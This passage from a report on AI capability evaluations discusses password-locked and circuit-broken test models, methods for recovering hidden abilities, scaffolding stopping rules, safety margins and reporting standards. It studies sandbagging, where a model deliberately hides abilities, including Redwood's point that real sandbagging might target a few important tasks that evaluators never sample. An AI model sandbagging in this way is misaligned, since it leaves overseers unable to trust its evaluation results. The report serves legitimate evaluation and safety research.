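Hofstätter and colleagues had built harder test models in 2025, which Niyigaba and colleagues reused. Some were password-locked. Others had also undergone "circuit breaking", which trains a model's internal activity to differ when the password is missing, as well as its answers. This should make the ability harder to recover. Each type came in two versions, one based on a raw Mistral model and one on a version trained to follow instructions:

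| Method | Locked, raw | Locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, raw | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer started for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise added to the model | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |

On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompting clearly beat fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues had found fine-tuning highly effective, but they warned that their models were a poor test of prompting because they had made no special effort to make the models resist it. The same may be true of the models here. The amount of training data could also explain part of the difference, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples for multiple-choice questions.

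Niyigaba and colleagues also propose a method that compares a model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it sandbags, then retrains only the attention heads (components that pass information between words) whose connections to related heads weaken most. In the first experiment, this gave scores of 64–77% on MMLU, better than ordinary fine-tuning for every model. But the method requires honest answers for comparison, and an evaluator who could already prompt the model to answer honestly would hardly need it. For the locked models, Niyigaba and colleagues replaced the honest answers with ones they had started for the model (prefilling), which works only if prefilling already recovers some of the ability.

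### Whether a password resembles a natural failure

Few natural cases of hidden ability are known, so researchers create artificial ones, such as models that answer well only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. In both cases, a detail in the prompt determines how well the model answers. An agent that stops halfway because it assumes a person will do the rest may also have an ability that a few examples would bring out.

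Other failures have different causes. The pipeline agent had lost the log, and fine-tuning would not restore it. A model that misunderstands a difficult technical concept may have no hidden ability to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues say their test covers only abilities that a prompt could bring out, not what a model might gain from tools or a scaffold. An evaluator whose methods unlock every test model therefore has good reason to doubt that sandbagging explains a failure, but still doesn't know whether a better scaffold would help.

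Artificial locking may also be too easy to undo. Fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models to be locked from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, though still few. The locked models in the main experiments had received special training in the hidden task, which might have made the ability easier to recover than a natural one.

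Redwood Research adds that this kind of test can only show that a method recovers performance someone has already observed, because researchers cannot put an ability behind a password unless they know how to bring it out. Redwood also expects real sandbagging, if it occurs, to be more selective. A model might underperform on a handful of important tasks that never appear among the training examples.

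METR suggests, but does not require, running the whole evaluation on a password-locked model and checking that the lock doesn't change the final score. This would be a useful check on an evaluator's prompting and fine-tuning. For a scaffold, a better check is to remove something the agent is known to need, such as the log that the pipeline baseline left out, and see whether people who don't know what was removed can identify it from the transcripts.

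### When to stop

An evaluator could keep trying scaffolds forever. METR's rule lets evaluators stop once they have addressed the five most important causes of failure, but the number five has no special justification. Suppose two agents each fail 60 development runs, and the five causes account for 50 of the first agent's failures but only 20 of the second's. The rule allows the evaluator to stop in both cases, although nobody has worked on the causes of most of the second agent's failures. A report should therefore state what share of the failures the five causes accounted for.

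One advantage of the rule is that an outsider can check it. METR asks for accounts of failed test runs, and a reviewer who reads them can accept real failures and tradeoffs. The reviewer can also accept a fixable failure if it never appeared during development or remained after work on the five biggest causes. The evaluator should continue anyway if an agent fails many easy tasks or follows instructions noticeably worse than older models do, because METR treats either result as a sign of poor elicitation.

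Evaluators can also stop when the score stops rising as the token budget grows. A plateau suggests that more tokens won't help in this scaffold, though another scaffold might use them better. In its 2024 evaluation of GPT-4o, which used similar simple scaffolds for all models, METR found that agents were worse than people at turning a larger budget into better results. But the cyber agents that AISI tested more recently were still improving at 50 million tokens. The limit METR observed therefore applied to those agents and tasks, and an evaluator who took it as a limit of language models in general would have stopped too soon. METR's protocol sets the budget to at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task, so a plateau far below that isn't a good reason to stop.

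The score may also level off over weeks of development. If a team at an AI company works for a month without getting much more out of a model, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed an easy trick, and later progress in agent design may make those gains possible with little effort. Noise can also make a rising score look flat. On 30 development tasks with one run each, the standard error of the gain between two versions of the scaffold is about 8 points if their results differ on a fifth of the tasks, so several real improvements of 3 points each could easily go unnoticed.

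METR's basic test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result. The most direct way to find out is to ask a second team to try. It should have the same model, budget and development tasks, and it should start without seeing the first team's scaffold, so that it doesn't adopt the first team's assumptions. Both teams then run their final scaffolds on new test tasks. If the second team scores 15 points higher, the first team's result was a poor estimate of the most the model can do. If the second team scores no higher, the estimate is more credible, provided that team was skilled enough to find an improvement.

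Sometimes an evaluator has to stop before meeting any of these conditions. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview in 2024, it found that they did no better than the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities. A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access to the models ended, so the scores were lower estimates of what the models could do. If an agent solves 40% of its tasks and half of its failures look fixable, better elicitation might raise its score to as high as 70%. An evaluator who runs out of time should report both the measured score and this higher estimate.

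### How large a safety margin should be

Even after careful elicitation, someone may later get better performance from the model. A safety margin allows for this. Under METR's protocol, the evaluator measures the model's performance, raises the score to allow for later elicitation or further training, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold at which the developer must take precautions.

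Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of eight hours and the model's measured horizon is two hours, so the horizon would have to quadruple to reach the threshold. Changing Claude Opus 4.7's scaffold produced a gain on the harder GAIA questions that was about large enough to do this, if Starace's faulty runs are excluded. A gain of that size on these tasks would bring the model to the threshold.

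Past gains from scaffolds are an unreliable guide for setting the margin, because they range from nothing detectable to 28 percentage points and depend heavily on the baseline, the tools and the tasks. Their average would not be enough, because the margin has to cover unusually large gains. If the gains on five earlier models were 0, 2, 4, 6 and 28 points, the average would be 8, and a margin of 8 points would have been too small for one of the five.

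Past gains also come from techniques that a careful evaluator has already used, so adding those gains again counts them twice. Later gains will come from techniques nobody has tried yet, which may help newer models more than older ones, as larger token budgets did in AISI's cyber tests. METR says it would like to find out by experiment how scores grow with elicitation effort, but until someone does, a margin is mostly a judgement.

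The exact margin matters less if the threshold is low enough. METR suggested in its protocol that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after further training with up to four times the computation. That made sense for 2024 models, but recent models have horizons of many hours, so evaluators can no longer rely on such a low threshold.

Retesting the model can replace part of the margin. Redwood Research notes that a developer who keeps a model on its own secure servers can repeat the evaluation as scaffolds improve and respond if the model becomes dangerous. The margin then only has to cover progress until the next test. A developer who publishes the model for anyone to download cannot take it back, so the margin has to cover all later progress. In both cases, METR recommends eventually comparing projected performance with actual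 performance, which would show whether the evaluator's margins tend to be too small.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge a remaining failure only if they know how hard the evaluator tried to remove it. For the pipeline comparison, the report should include:

- the exact version of both scaffolds, the model and the software on the test machine
- the token budget, and whether the agent knew it
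- the number of development runs and hours of work that went into each scaffold
- the configurations that the evaluator tried and discarded, with their development scores
- any runs excluded or repeated, the reasons, and the result if they count as failures
- the remaining failures by class, here 10 spurious, 12 tradeoffs and 26 real
- the claim that the results support, which is that the new scaffold raised the success rate by 8 points on these debugging tasks, with an interval from –1 to 17

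People often leave out the discarded configurations, but a reader needs them to know whether the final scaffold was chosen from two or from forty.

METR's guidelines cover much of this list. Evaluators following them explain the failed runs and any warning signs. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe any safety margin they used is sufficient. METR doesn't expect them to rule out every improvement, because another team that tried 100 strategies might find one that works within a week. The guidelines don't call for the hours spent or a full list of discarded configurations. Readers need that information to judge the first declaration, because a team that has barely tried can honestly say it knows of no easy improvement.

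CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a draft guide called AI 800-2 in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. The list above fits these stages, since the claim depends on the objective, the scaffold and budget are part of running the test, and the exclusions and remaining failures are part of the analysis. The draft's practices are voluntary and apply to agents as well as language models. The International Network refers evaluators to this draft and to METR's protocol for topics its own guide doesn't cover, including scaffold design.

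In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), one auditor read each paper and its public code and scored each required disclosure 0, 0.5 or 1, with a sentence of justification. The auditor found that some papers described the software environment but omitted its digest, a code that identifies the exact version. Someone who rebuilds such an environment a year later may get different software and a different score. The audit is a small pilot, and nobody checked whether a second auditor would agree. The full text of two papers would not load, so the auditor relied on their abstracts and code and may have marked some details as missing that were in the papers.

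*Frontier Lag* (2026) is a much larger audit of how academic papers misrepresent AI capabilities. The team found papers by searching for keywords in titles and abstracts, which misses, for example, a medical paper that mentions "a conversational assistant" in its abstract and names GPT-4 only in the methods. To estimate how many papers the search missed, they checked a random sample of 9,815 other records. They estimate that the audit captured about 60% of the relevant papers published since 2023 in the two subject areas they checked, and missed about 4,800. Papers that don't name the model in the title or abstract may also be vaguer about its version and settings, so the audit may make reporting look better than it is.
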